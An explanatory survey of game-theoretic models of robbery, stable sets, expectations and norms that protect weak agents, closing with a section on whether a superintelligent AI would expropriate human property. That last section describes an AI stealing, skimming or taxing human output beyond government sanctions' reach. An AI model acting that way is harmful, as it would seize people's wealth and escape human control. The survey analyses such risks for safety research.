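When wealth is power, (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) passes the one-step test because agent 1 can reach only (3/4, 0, 1/4) by robbing agent 2, and that allocation lies outside the stable set. But agent 1 can then rob agent 3 as well, and it prefers the final allocation, (1, 0, 0), to both earlier ones. So (1, 0, 0) indirectly dominates (1/2, 1/4, 1/4), and agent 3 is no longer protected.

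Dutta and Vohra prove that, for any number of agents, the only farsighted stable set of this game is the core, which consists of the allocations where one agent owns everything or two own half each. In their version, a coalition can make a move only if it is richer than the agents who lose by it and the move leaves everyone else's wealth unchanged. This rules out gifts to bystanders, which could leave the recipients worse off after later moves.

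Nothing outside the core survives. If the owners are unequal, the richest can rob the poorest owner, which makes it richer than any other single agent, and then rob the rest one at a time. If three or more owners are equal, two of them can rob the others one at a time and share the loot equally until they have half each. So farsighted robbers are worse for the weak in this game than shortsighted ones, as long as only the robbers look ahead.

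### Jordan's shared expectation

Jordan let the victims and bystanders look ahead too. In his model, all agents share an *expectation*, a function f that assigns to each allocation x the allocation f(x) where they think things will end. Nothing further happens there, so f(f(x)) = f(x). When somebody proposes a move from x to y, the agents look past y to f(y). Let W be the agents who have more at f(y) than at x, and L the agents who have less. Then y *dominates x in expectation* if

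π(W, x) > π(L, x).

An expectation is *consistent* if agents expect an allocation to last exactly when no other allocation dominates it in expectation, and if every change they expect satisfies the inequality above. The *farsighted core* is the set of allocations agents expect to last.

Jordan proved that every stable set of a pillage game is the farsighted core for some consistent expectation. Given a stable set V, suppose agents expect every allocation in V to last and every allocation outside V to change to some member of V that dominates it. They then expect any proposed move to end in V, wherever it leads at first, so the move succeeds only if a member of V dominates the starting allocation in the ordinary sense. Internal stability rules this out when the starting allocation is in V, and external stability guarantees such a member when it is not. The reasoning also works in reverse,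 so a consistent expectation always produces a stable set, and Kerber and colleagues describe the two ideas as equivalent.

If agent 1 robs agent 2 at (1/2, 1/4, 1/4), everybody expects it to take agent 3's quarter next, so they compare the present allocation with the final result, (1, 0, 0). Agents 2 and 3 would both lose, and their combined holdings of 1/2 are enough to stop agent 1 at the first robbery.

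If the agents expected agent 1 to stop at (3/4, 0, 1/4), agent 3 would stand aside and agent 1 would rob agent 2. But this expectation is not consistent, because agent 1 could then take agent 3's share and would want to. Agent 3 only has to predict that next move correctly. Jung, restating and extending Jordan's result, shows that all consistent expectations in this game protect the same allocations.

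There can be more than one consistent expectation about what follows an unstable allocation. From (0.4, 0.35, 0.25), the agents could expect any two of them to rob the third and end with half each. They could also expect agent 1 to take 0.1 from agent 2 and stop at (1/2, 1/4, 1/4). The distribution of force permits all four results, so who loses depends only on which one the agents all expect.

Expectations matter more in the four-agent game built by Mackenzie, Kerber and Rowat, which has two stable sets. At allocation A, the three weak agents own (0.10, 0.57, 0.33). Weak agents 1 and 3 could rob weak agent 2 and move to C, where the three own (0.45, 0.10, 0.45). If everybody expects C to give way to B, which is (0.10, 0.33, 0.57), weak agent 1 would end with the 0.10 it has now and has no reason to help. Weak agent 3 is too poor to defeat weak agent 2 alone, so A is safe. If everybody instead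 expects C to last, weak agent 1 stands to gain 0.35, so it joins the robbery and the robbery succeeds. Both expectations are consistent and the distribution of force is the same in both cases, so weak agent 2 is protected only by a shared belief, which is a norm as defined at the start.

In Jordan's model, agent 1's ability to move from (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) to (3/4, 0, 1/4) depends on what agents expect to happen afterwards. Dutta and Vohra object that a coalition's power to make a move should not depend on later moves. Jung had earlier made the opposite complaint about two other theories of farsighted coalitions, which concentrate on the foresight of the winning side. Potential victims can forecast too, so these theories may leave out allocations that the victims would successfully defend.

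Dutta and Vohra disagree with Jordan about what agent 3 may do while agent 1 is robbing agent 2. Dutta and Vohra assume that agent 3 stays out of the fight, even though a farsighted agent 3 would want to join. Jordan lets it join, but treats the whole chain of robberies as a single contest that the agents settle before it begins. His model fits better if bystanders can come to a victim's defence in time. If a robbery is over before they can act, agent 3's quarter of the wealth is not safe.

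### Moves nobody would choose, and beliefs that disagree

Farsighted stable sets have two other defects, which Dutta and Vohra show with small examples. In one example, agents 1 and 2 start at outcome a with payoffs of (1, 1). Agent 1 can move to b, where both get nothing, and agent 2 can then choose between c, with payoffs (10, 10), and d, with payoffs (0, 20). The farsighted stable set excludes a because both agents would gain by moving from a through b to c. But agent 2 prefers d, which would leave agent 1 with nothing, so agent 1 should stay at a.

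M. S. Chwe had proposed a more cautious test in 1994, the *largest consistent set*. It keeps an outcome if every move away from it *might* lead to a result that some of the movers would not prefer to the start. This gives the right answer in the example. But if c gives the agents (10, 20) and d gives them (0, 10), agent 2 will choose c, so agent 1 should move. Chwe's test still keeps a, because agent 2 might choose d. Neither test takes account of what later movers would prefer. Chwe's assumes that they may do what the first mover fears, and the other test assumes that they will do what the first mover hopes.

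The remaining defect of the farsighted stable set is that it lets agents act on conflicting beliefs about the same choice. In one example, three agents get 1 each at outcome a and at outcome b. Agent 1 can move from a to c, and agent 2 can move from b to c. At c everyone gets 0, and agent 3 chooses between d, with payoffs (0, 3, 3), and e, with payoffs (3, 0, 3). The farsighted stable set excludes both a and b, because agent 1 leaves a hoping for e while agent 2 leaves b hoping for d. If the agents shared one belief about agent 3's choice, only one of them would move, and that belief would determine whether a or b lasts. Either belief is reasonable, because agent 3 gets 3 at both d and e.

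### Rational expectations and the value of distrust

To repair these defects, Dutta and Vohra use a more detailed expectation. For each allocation, it specifies the next allocation and the coalition that will make the move, and every chain of expected moves must come to an end. They call the expectation *rational* if it meets three conditions:

- Where agents expect no move, no coalition can make one whose expected final result would benefit all its members.
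- Where they expect a chain of moves, each coalition in it prefers the final result to the allocation at which it acts.
- A coalition that they expect to move has no alternative whose final result all its members would prefer.

The allocations at which agents expect no move form a *rational expectations farsighted stable set*. In the *strong* version, the last condition also covers any other coalition that shares a member with the one expected to move, because a joint move needs every member's consent and a member with a better offer can leave.

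In their main example, four agents each hold a quarter of the wealth in the game where wealth is power. Agents 1 and 2 consider robbing agent 4. The table shows two ways this could continue.

| Stage | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Agent 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal division | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Agents 1 and 2 rob agent 4 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.25 | 0 |
| *If they stay together:* they rob agent 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
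| *If agent 1 deserts:* it robs agent 3 alone | 0.625 | 0.375 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent 1 then robs agent 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under the weaker definition, agents may expect the partners, agents 1 and 2, to stay together, since no other move would be better for both. Each partner doubles its wealth, so equal division does not last. Under the strong definition, agents cannot expect this, because agent 1 would do better by robbing agent 3 without agent 2, and agent 2 has the same incentive to act without agent 1. If the agents expect one partner to desert, the other foresees being ruined and refuses to rob agent 4.

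Three agents who rob the fourth do no better. Each would hold a third of the wealth, but two of them would then rob the other, who would lose everything. No agent can safely start pillaging, so the equal division lasts.

With four agents, the strong definition allows only one set, the core plus the equal division. The weaker definition allows either that set or the core alone, so whether weak agents are safe depends on which of the two the agents all expect. Stricter rationality helps weak agents in this example because the robbers can trust each other less.

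Dutta and Vohra prove that, for any number of agents, the equal splits among 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, up to that number, form a strong set. An equal split among five is not safe, because four of the owners can rob the fifth and settle at a quarter each. An allocation like (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) is not safe either, because agent 1 can rob one of the others without help and then take everything.

The protection of equal owners depends on which coalitions may pre-empt an expected move. If any coalition could do so, even one that shared no member with the movers, then after the robbery of agent 4, agent 2 would want to act before agent 1 deserted, and agent 1 would want to act before agent 2. No expectation about what happens next could satisfy a definition that allowed this. The strong definition avoids the problem by letting one of them go first, but the theory does not explain which one or why.

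### When agents remember

In all these definitions, agents expect the same thing to follow an allocation however they reached it, so they cannot treat an agent who broke a bargain differently from one who kept it. Dutta and Vartiainen drop this restriction and let expectations depend on who made which earlier moves. They observe that people are less willing to join with those they no longer trust.

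In one example, three agents get 3 each at outcome a. Any two can force a move to outcome b, where nobody gets anything. From b, any two can make a deal that gives them 4 each and leaves the third with nothing.

Without memory, the equal outcome cannot last, because agents must expect some particular pair to make a deal at b, and that pair gains by breaking up a. With memory, the deal they expect can depend on which pair broke up a. If agents 1 and 2 break it up, everybody expects agents 2 and 3 to make the deal. Agent 1 would fall from 3 to nothing, so it refuses to take part. A similar expectation deters each of the other pairs.

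The punishment falls on only one of the two offenders. Agent 2 would get 4 for its part in the breach, but it cannot act without agent 1. The punishers also gain by punishing, since they get 4 each instead of nothing.

This restraint depends on what the agents expect. They could just as consistently expect each pair that breaks up the arrangement to make the deal itself, and the equal outcome would then be unstable. If agents also have memory, many more outcomes can be stable, so the theory predicts less about which will occur.

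Memory does not make empty threats effective. Dutta and Vartiainen extend the example with an outcome that gives agents 1 and 2 a payoff of 1 each and agent 3 a payoff of −0.25. Agent 3 can move from there to b. Agents 1 and 2 could then punish it by choosing an outcome that gives it −0.5 and themselves 1 each. Under Chwe's test, this threat can deter agent 3. But agents 1 and 2 could instead get 4 each from their own deal, which leaves agent 3 with 0, so agent 3 should ignore the threat. Every outcome stable under Dutta and Vartiainen's definition also passes Chwe's test, but the reverse does not hold.

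They also prove that every game with finitely many outcomes has a stable set with memory, even if it has no stable set without memory. The theorem does not cover Jordan's pillage games, because they have infinitely many allocations, but it would cover a version in which wealth came in indivisible coins.

Memory cannot restore the third agent's quarter under Dutta and Vohra's rules either. Once agent 1 has robbed agent 2, it owns three quarters of the wealth, and the others are too weak to punish it. They have to resist before the first robbery succeeds, as they do in Jordan's model.

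### Foresight alone, or a particular belief

In the model of Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, the mutual fear among rulers does not depend on a convention. Agents who expect to lose in a second purge block the first. A chain of purges that all its participants want can therefore have only one step, so one-step and farsighted reasoning give the same result.

Dutta and Vohra work through a case with powers 2, 4, 6 and 8. Three groups of three could take over and then be safe from further purges. Under their weaker definition, the agents could expect any of these groups to rule, including the one with powers 4, 6 and 8. But the agents with 6 and 8 would get larger shares if they joined with the agent with 2 instead of the agent with 4. The strong definition allows for such desertions and leaves only the least powerful group, with powers 2, 4 and 6. Acemoglu and colleagues' rule selects the same group.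 Its members are safe from one another because each can work out what would follow a purge and could not rationally expect anything else.

A game with a veto is very different. Suppose that agent 1 must belong to any winning coalition but needs at least one of the other two. Dutta and Vohra show that one can choose any number a between 0 and 1, set b = (1 − a)/2, and obtain a strong set with three divisions:

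(a, b, b), (a + b, b, 0) and (a + b, 0, b).

If a = 0.4, these are (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), (0.7, 0.3, 0) and (0.7, 0, 0.3). Suppose agent 1 takes 0.8. The other two then have at most 0.2 between them, so they walk out together. All three get nothing for the moment, but they expect to agree on (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) next. If they instead expected to agree on (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) after a breakdown, agent 1 could keep up to 0.95. Foresight limits agent 1 in both cases, but how much it can take depends on what all three expect to follow a breakdown.

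That belief can restrain agent 1 only because agent 1 needs a partner. A decisive agent needs no partner, so every rational expectation must end with that agent owning everything, with or without memory. The others may agree on a punishment for taking their property, but none of them can carry it out.

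## Models in which norms bind the strongest, 2007 to 2022

In Jordan's games, a decisive agent takes everything partly because it always wants more. *Equilibrium in the Jungle* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 2007) instead limits how much each agent can consume. Agents rank from strongest to weakest, and a stronger agent can take anything a weaker one holds without losing anything. Wealth does not add to strength, and agents never form coalitions, so nobody can resist the strongest.

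A *jungle equilibrium* is a division of the goods at which no agent wants anything that is unclaimed or held by a weaker agent. One results when the strongest agent takes its favourite bundle of goods, the second strongest chooses from what is left, and so on down the ranking. Economists call this procedure serial dictatorship. Under standard assumptions about preferences, the resulting division is *efficient*, meaning that no other division would make one agent better off without making another worse off.

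Richter and Rubinstein (2024), in *No Prices No Games!*, explain the model with houses, of which each agent can occupy only one. Suppose there are three houses and three agents, numbered from strongest to weakest, with these preferences:

| Agent | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | b | c |
| 2 | b | a | c |
| 3 | a | c | b |

Agent 1 takes house a, agent 2 takes b and agent 3 gets c. Agents 2 and 3 keep their houses only because agent 1 has no use for a second one, so no norm protects them.

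Piccione and Rubinstein acknowledge that the strongest agent would get everything if its consumption had no limit. They reply that bodies limit consumption, and that people want enormous wealth mainly for status or for influence over others, motives that standard market models also leave out. This is a fair defence of the model as a counterpart to market theory, but it is less reassuring about an agent who could take everything, because such an agent might want influence over others.

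A strong agent can harm a weaker one without gaining anything. If agent 1 likes houses a and b equally and agent 2 prefers a, agent 1 may still occupy a, and nothing in the model makes it move. When strong agents care about what others have, an equilibrium may not exist. Richter and Rubinstein put three houses on a circle and suppose that agents 1 and 2 each want to live immediately clockwise of the other. Agent 3 always lives immediately clockwise of one of them, so the other evicts agent 3 and takes its house, and no equilibrium exists.

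Rubinstein calls the 2007 article a rhetorical exercise about what economics students learn. Textbooks recommend markets partly because their outcomes are efficient, but jungle outcomes are efficient too. In the version with houses, every efficient assignment is the jungle equilibrium for some ranking of strength. Efficiency alone therefore cannot show that a distribution of property is fair or that the weak are safe.

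### Force that needs a reason

In *Equilibrium in a civilized jungle*, Rubinstein and Yildiz (2022) added a norm to this model. To take an object, an agent now needs both strength and a reason that the society accepts. A *language* is a set of accepted criteria, each of which ranks the agents, for example by wealth, intelligence or education.

Each object has a group made up of its present holder and everyone who prefers it to what they have. An agent in this group is *justified* if at least one criterion ranks that agent strictly above all the others in the group. A *civilized equilibrium* is an assignment in which each object's holder is the strongest justified agent in that object's group. The criteria thus determine who may claim an object, and strength matters only when several agents may.

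Suppose the three agents have the same preferences as before and accept seniority as the only criterion. Agent 3 is the most senior, followed by agent 1 and then agent 2. Agent 3 now gets house a, agent 1 gets b and agent 2 gets c.

| House | Holder | Others who want it | Justified by seniority |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | agent 3 | agents 1 and 2 | agent 3 |
| b | agent 1 | agent 2 | agent 1 |
| c | agent 2 | nobody | agent 2 |

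Agent 1 could overpower agent 3, but gets only its second choice because agent 3 is more senior. The jungle assignment is no longer an equilibrium, because if agent 1 held house a, agent 3 would want it and would be the only one of the two with an acceptable claim. With a single strict ranking, the only civilized equilibrium is serial dictatorship in the order of that ranking, so strength has no effect.

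### When the strong can choose their reasons

The restraint disappears if the society also accepts wealth as a criterion and agent 1 is the richest, followed by agents 2 and 3. Agent 3 can still claim house a by seniority, but agent 1 can now claim it by wealth. Both claims are justified, so agent 1 gets the house because it is stronger. Agent 2 then gets b and agent 3 gets c, the same allocation as in the jungle.

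Rubinstein and Yildiz deliberately let agents pick whichever criterion suits them, as people often do. In their most permissive example, "I am who I am" is an acceptable reason, so everyone can justify everything and the allocation depends only on strength. They take the set of accepted criteria as given, but a strong agent with any say over that set could escape the constraint by adding one criterion that favours it.

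Norms that bind the strongest agent can prevent an equilibrium from existing. In one example, the strongest agent comes second on both of the society's two criteria. It can take an object from either rival alone, since it outranks each of them on one criterion. But when both rivals want the same object, the strongest agent has no claim, because one rival is best on the first criterion and the other is best on the second. Whether the strongest agent may keep its favourite object therefore depends on what the others hold. For some preferences, every possible assignment gives one agent a valid claim against another, so no equilibrium exists.

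In another example, the two strongest of four agents hold each other's favourite objects and would both gain from a swap. They cannot swap, because the strongest agent would then hold an object that two weaker agents also want, and each criterion ranks one of those two above the strongest. The only equilibrium is therefore inefficient.

Rubinstein and Yildiz found a condition that rules out such problems. This condition, which they call *weak L-concavity*, amounts to every agent having some criterion on which it ranks above all weaker agents. When it holds, the jungle equilibrium is also a civilized equilibrium. When it fails and the criteria allow no ties, there are generally preferences for which no civilized equilibrium is efficient. Exceptions are possible only when some agent ranks just below another in strength but above it on every criterion, as agent 3 does relative to agent 2 in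 the seniority example.

If the strongest agent outranks everybody on some criterion, it can justify taking any object it wants, so it always gets its first choice. The condition therefore implies that, apart from the exceptions, a language never restrains the strongest agent if it guarantees an efficient equilibrium whatever the agents want.

### A norm that nobody enforces

An agent who breaks the norm in this model faces no penalty. Suppose agent 1 ignores seniority and moves into house a. Agent 3 can object, but it is weaker, and agents do not form coalitions. Agent 1 stays out only because the definition of equilibrium ignores unjustified force. Rubinstein and Yildiz openly describe justifiability as a prerequisite for the use of power. Their model assumes that agents obey the norm and derives what follows.

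They compare their equilibrium with the stable set of von Neumann and Morgenstern, since in both theories an outcome lasts if somebody can answer each valid objection to it. But in the majority game of 1944, agent 3 answers a robbery by recruiting one of the robbers, whereas in the civilized jungle, agent 3 answers agent 1 with an argument about seniority.

One could defend the model as describing a small part of a larger society. Piccione and Rubinstein mention office car parks, where seniority decides who gets the best places. A physically strong junior employee leaves the manager's space alone because the company would step in. On this reading, the strength ranking covers only what agents can do within the rules, and someone outside the model enforces those rules. Agent 1 is then not really decisive. But if it is stronger than everyone inside and outside the model, it has no reason to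 respect seniority unless it wants to.

To explain why a strong agent would hold back, a model needs to include something that the agent would lose by not doing so.

### Owners who block a profitable transfer

Agents in Jordan's original pillage games divide a fixed total. His *Power and efficiency in production pillage games* makes the total depend on who holds the resources. Some transfers can then benefit everyone in principle, but they also change who is strong.

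Suppose two agents each own half of the land, and strength comes from land alone. Agent 1 grows 10 sacks of grain on its half, and agent 2 grows 30 on the other. Agent 2 could grow 60 sacks if it had all the land, so it could give 15 to agent 1 and keep 45, leaving both better off. But once agent 2 had all the land, agent 1 couldn't force it to hand over the grain. Agent 1 therefore refuses to give up its half, which it can do because the two are equally strong, and the society produces 40 sacks instead of 60.

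The owner can block the transfer, which protects it from robbery but wastes a third of the possible harvest. A promise of compensation would solve the problem if agent 1 could believe it.

The stable set usually cannot support every efficient allocation in these games, so Jordan extends it to what he calls the *legitimate set*. He shows that, for a large class of power functions, the legitimate set can support them all. This result concerns what a society could treat as legitimate, and it leaves open why the stronger party would comply. The balance of power does not protect anyone from a decisive agent, so any protection from legitimacy would have to work without the threat of superior force.

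### A ruler who benefits from a court

In the land example, agent 2 cannot bind itself to pay once it has become strong. Myerson (2008), in *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, found a similar problem at the origin of political power. A would-be ruler needs supporters to win, and they will fight only if they expect a reward. After the victory, the ruler has no immediate need for them and would rather keep the money.

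In Myerson's model, the ruler of an island collects a steady revenue, and challengers arrive at random times. The ruler must defeat each of them in battle to stay in power. With n captains against a challenger's m, its chance of winning is

nˢ / (nˢ + mˢ),

where the exponent s plays the same part as r in Polborn and Polborn's model. Fighting is costly for the captains, who receive nothing if their leader loses.

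Myerson works through a case with revenue of 90 per year (if the year is the unit of time), a challenger every five years on average, a discount rate of 5%, a cost of 5 to each captain per battle, and s = 1.5. In equilibrium, each leader has 30 captains, so either side wins with probability 1/2. A captain must get 2.5 per year to be willing to fight. The ruler therefore pays the captains 75 of the 90 in revenue and keeps 15.

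Whether the captains can trust the ruler to pay depends on what they can do if the ruler cheats. The table shows how much each course of action is worth to a ruler in peacetime, allowing for the chance of later defeat.

| What the ruler does | What the captains do | Value to the ruler |
|---|---|---|
| pays as promised | fight for it in the next battle | 100 |
| keeps all the revenue | stay away from the next battle | 360 |
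| keeps all the revenue | bring it down at once | 0 |

If the captains can punish cheating only by staying away from the next battle, the ruler prefers to cheat, because it can keep the whole revenue until a challenger comes. The captains foresee this and refuse to fight, so a leader who cannot promise credibly gets no support and has no chance of winning power. If the captains can instead remove a cheating ruler at once, the ruler prefers to pay them, and they fight because they expect to be paid.

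Myerson calls the second arrangement a *weak court* and the third a *strong court*. A court here is a place where supporters meet regularly and learn whether the ruler has cheated any of them. He also considers an *absolute* leader, who deals with each captain separately, so the others don't learn when one goes unpaid. In the same numerical case, an absolute leader cannot raise any force if rivals have more than about 12 captains each. The limit is about 16 with a weak court and about 38 with a strong court. Competition favours leaders whose own supporters can bring them down, and an ambitious leader would want to create such a court.

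The captains carry out the punishment themselves, without an outside enforcer. When one complains, the others no longer expect to be paid or expect one another to fight, so each has good reason to abandon the ruler. The strong court also depends on rivals, because Myerson assumes that a ruler who has visibly lost its supporters faces an immediate challenge.

This restraint counts as a norm because it depends on what the captains and the ruler expect of one another. With different expectations, the same captains and ruler could be in an equilibrium where nobody trusts the ruler or fights for it, and the ruler pays nobody.

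The ruler's power may also rest on a shared expectation. Myerson imagines pairs of peasants who arrive at the same ripe field. If only one claims the harvest, that peasant gains, but if both claim it, they fight and both lose. Each pair benefits if both recognise the same person as entitled to decide who harvests. That person can charge for the decision, which explains how a ruler can collect revenue in peacetime without soldiers. Such a ruler is strong only while people recognise that entitlement, whereas the strength of a decisive agent in Jordan's sense doesn't depend on what anyone believes.

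A court does not necessarily protect people outside it. Courtiers may go on trusting a ruler who robs an outsider because they see no threat to themselves. But they could come to treat a violation of a constitution as a sign that their own rewards are in danger. Myerson suggests that this is how formal constitutions acquire force, especially if the ruler promised to respect the constitution while recruiting supporters. The threat of a reaction from those supporters then protects ordinary people, who need not be able to defend themselves.

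The court also does not have to share its gains equally to be effective. If all members must receive equal shares, each new member reduces the others' shares by more, so they admit fewer people. In Myerson's example, an oligarchy with equal shares has only 18 members when its rivals are also oligarchies, whereas a monarch competing with other monarchs has 30 captains.

Tyrants such as Ivan the Terrible and Stalin are a difficulty for this theory because they terrorised their own courtiers. Myerson replies that a tyrant can sow enough suspicion to stop supporters from acting together, making the regime absolute. He argues that early supporters would not have helped such a leader if they had foreseen the terror, so they must have made a mistake. He may be right about how these tyrants rose, but his argument also implies that a leader can dismantle the court after it has served its purpose.

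The constraint would not hold against a decisive agent. An agent who could defeat every challenger alone would need no captains, so their withdrawal would not weaken it. If an agent never faced a challenger, its captains could not threaten to desert it in the next battle. Myerson's argument applies most strongly to leaders who still depend on other people to gain power. It can continue to apply afterwards only if those people remain able to bring the leader down.

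### Sharing power to make property safe

Myerson's ruler has to keep its promises to those who fight for it. Guimaraes and Sheedy (2010), in *A model of equilibrium institutions*, asked when a ruling group would also protect the property of people without power. Their society has a very large number of identical individuals. Some belong to an "army", which makes the rules and collects taxes, and the rest produce goods. The army chooses its size and the tax to make its average member as well off as possible while avoiding a rebellion.

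Anyone may rebel, including members of the army. The rebels must overcome the members who remain loyal, at a total cost of δ times the number of loyal members, where δ measures the army's strength. If the rebellion succeeds, a new army takes over and faces the same threat.

If each producer makes 1 unit, δ = 0.5, and people value each extra unit equally, the army consists of a quarter of the population. Each member gets 1.125 units, and each producer keeps 0.625 after a tax of 0.375. A producer who joined a successful rebellion and won a place in the next army would gain 0.5, exactly their share of the fighting cost. If the army raised the tax further without growing, producers would rebel. So although the army could write any rule it liked, it leaves producers more than half of what they make.

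Investment is harder to protect. Producers can put in effort now to create capital that pays off later, but once the capital exists, everyone who does not own it would gain from new rules that confiscate it. The army can easily make such rules, because if all its members rebel together, nobody is left to fight them. They can then destroy the old rules without losses and return to power under new ones. Producers expect this, so they do not invest.

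The army can prevent it by taking in more members than it would otherwise want. In the example, any army that forms after a rebellion consists of a quarter of the population, however much capital there is. Suppose the present army has 30% of the population. If five-sixths of its members rebelled to form the smaller army, the other sixth would lose their places and would fight to keep the old rules. The rebellion would then cost 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025 in total, or 0.1 for each rebel. The capital is safe from this rebellion as long as each rebel would gain no more than 0.1 by seizing it.

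The extra members who protect the capital defend the rules because the rules give them a share of the taxes. They do not own the capital or care about the people who do. The model's main attraction is that it derives secure property for people without power from the selfishness of people who have some.

Capital still gets less protection than would be best for society as a whole. Protecting it better requires a larger army, and every member must get the same income, or the dissatisfied would join a rebellion. Expanding the army therefore reduces the shares of those already in it, so they stop too early and tax capital too heavily. By contrast, the army provides public goods at the efficient level, because these do not require it to share power. Guimaraes and Sheedy see a similar reluctance to share power in the Stuart kings' resistance to Parliament in seventeenth-century England.

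Guimaraes and Sheedy assume that institutions cannot change without a rebellion and that people follow the existing rules until one occurs. They defend this by supposing that society coordinates on punishing anyone who breaks a rule or fails to punish a rule-breaker, but they do not model the punishment. They do derive resistance to a change of rules, which comes from members of the army who would lose their positions.

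That resistance depends on nobody being strong enough to rule alone. Guimaraes and Sheedy assume identical individuals, each a negligible part of the whole, so no individual in their model is decisive. An army can confiscate capital without a fight when all its members agree, and a single ruler would need nobody else's agreement. The ruler could admit partners to make its promises credible, but this would work only if the partners could defeat the ruler.

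### Forty minutes of anarchy

The models so far assume that agents know what others will do and choose accordingly. Smith, Skarbek and Wilson (2012), in *Anarchy, Groups, and Conflict*, tested in a laboratory whether people without an enforcer would form groups that keep property safe. They took the idea from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that people in anarchy would form protective associations, and that the strongest one in an area would eventually absorb the rest.

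Smith and colleagues recruited 72 undergraduates at George Mason University and divided them into twelve sessions of six. The six subjects started with 19, 21, 23, 25, 27 and 29 units, and those who did better on a quiz got more. Each unit could earn money, attack others or defend against attacks, but only one of these at a time. An attack succeeded with probability

attacking units / (attacking units + defending units).

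A successful attacker acting alone took one of the victim's earning units. Units used for attack or defence were safe from theft but earned nothing. The subjects could all see one another's holdings, write messages to everybody and give units away.

In half the sessions, subjects could also form groups. Members automatically shared their defences, could lend one another attacking units, and had a private channel for messages. They could leave their group but could not be expelled from it.

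Smith and colleagues measured efficiency as the average share of units put into earning money over the forty minutes, because a peaceful society would have put all its units there. They expected groups to raise efficiency.

| Session | Without groups | With groups |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.6% | 22.7% |
| 2 | 88.2% | 34.4% |
| 3 | 11.6% | 17.6% |
| 4 | 14.7% | 26.7% |
| 5 | 13.7% | 13.3% |
| 6 | 21.8% | 51.4% |
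| Average | 35.1% | 27.7% |

Groups did not help. Average outcomes were worse with them, contrary to Nozick's argument, but the difference is not statistically significant, and six sessions of each kind are too few to show that groups do harm. Most of the societies did badly with or without groups. Subjects earned $14.50 on average, while someone who started with 24 units and earned undisturbed for the whole session would have made about $44.

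The subjects did not reliably form one large group either. In two sessions, two rival groups persisted for most of the time. In a third, all six subjects belonged to the same group at one point but kept robbing one another as much as before. Group membership created no expectation that members would respect each other's property, and the rules let members attack one another independently of the group's pooled forces.

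Four of the twelve societies reached full cooperation at some point, two with groups and two without. In each case a subject proposed a general truce and the others came to believe in it. One subject in a session without groups stated the threat behind the agreement: "if someone gets greedy everyone else will just steal from them". In the most peaceful session, a subject broke the truce once, the victim immediately took a unit back, and the thefts stopped. Subjects in that session also began returning units they had stolen before the agreement.

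These truces are close to norms, but letting subjects talk was not enough to produce them. Efficiency was no higher in the sessions without groups than in a similar earlier experiment by Powell and Wilson (2008), where subjects could not communicate. In one of the failed sessions, most subjects were ready to stop fighting, but one holdout did not answer and they never clearly reached an agreement.

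The experiment had no decisive agent. The richest subject began with 29 of the 144 units, so the others could always have combined against anyone who broke a truce. The closest thing to a dominant coalition appeared in the last session with groups, where one well-organised group pooled its attacking units and robbed the other subjects heavily. Halfway through, one of its leading members proposed a truce and invited the victims to join. They all eventually did, and by the end every unit was earning money.

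That group had a material reason to stop, because the units it used for attack could earn nothing while the fighting lasted. A coalition that could keep everyone else under its power without tying up its own resources would not have had this reason.

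## Would a superintelligence leave people their property? Models of 2025 and 2026

A *superintelligence*, an AI system far more capable than people at nearly all tasks, might be able to rob people and lose almost nothing by it. In Jordan's original games, it would own everything if it were decisive. But the total wealth in those games is fixed, so robbery cannot shrink it. Some recent models assume that people keep producing wealth but produce less after being robbed, so a robber who takes everything one year may find little to take the next.

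These models do not use Jordan's power functions, so comparisons between them and pillage games are inferences.

### An AI that wants zinc

Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, imagines an AI that wants only to make paperclips and gives no weight to human welfare. It needs zinc, which people own, and can buy it or steal it. Thompson then removes people's protections one at a time. He ranks the payoffs but gives them no values, so the numbers below are illustrations.

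At first a government can still punish the AI. Suppose the AI gains 10 from a theft that goes unpunished and 6 from trade, and loses 5 if the government punishes it. People lose 8 if they let a theft pass. If they would lose only 3 by recovering the stolen goods and punishing the AI, they will do it, and the AI foresees this and trades. If they would lose 9, they will do nothing, so the AI steals. Sanctions deter the AI only when people would rather carry them out than accept the theft, which means people would put up with small thefts.

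Now suppose that no government can punish the AI, but equally strong AIs control the neighbouring areas. People can move part of their zinc production to a rival's area. The game repeats indefinitely, and the AI has a new option, which is to *skim*, taking enough to profit but not enough to drive people away. Let S be its gain from taking everything once, T its gain per period from skimming, and s its income per period after people have fled. Let δ be its discount factor, the value today of one unit received a period later. A patient AI has a δ close to 1. Skimming forever is worth T/(1 − δ), and taking everything is worth S + δs/(1 − δ), so the AI skims if

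δ(S − s) ≥ S − T.

If S = 10, T = 6 and s = 2, the AI skims whenever δ is at least 1/2.

People's threat to leave is credible only if the rival would take less than everything. Thompson suggests that the rival might need less zinc or be more benevolent. If every rival were as greedy as the local AI, or if the AIs agreed not to compete, moving would achieve nothing.

Thompson next considers an AI with no rivals, so people have nowhere else to go. The same inequality applies, with a tax in place of skimming, but income now falls after a complete robbery because people who have lost everything see little point in producing more. The economist Mancur Olson used this reasoning to explain why a secure autocrat, who has what Olson called an "encompassing interest" in his subjects' output, may tax them instead of plundering them. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be very patient, since software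 can be backed up and has no natural lifespan. He therefore warns against proposals to improve safety by making AIs care only about the near future, because a powerful but short-sighted AI would have more reason to take everything at once.

In this version people make no choices, and they keep only what the AI benefits from leaving them. Thompson applies the same reasoning to slavery, arguing that a patient owner would give slaves food, health care and education if this raised their output over the long run. Such restraint would protect people from ruin but would hardly give them property.

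Thompson adds that the AI might commit to a fixed tax schedule or a cap on its share if people would then produce enough extra zinc to offset what it gave up. The army in Guimaraes and Sheedy's model could make such a promise by admitting members who would fight to keep the rules. A lone AI has no such members, so only the prospect of lower production after a breach could keep it from breaking the promise.

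### Paying before there is anything to steal

In Thompson's last case, the AI has no interest in the future. It has only one chance to take zinc, perhaps because many AIs have weak claims to the same people's output. If people mine a large amount, the AI will steal it, so they mine only what they need for themselves.

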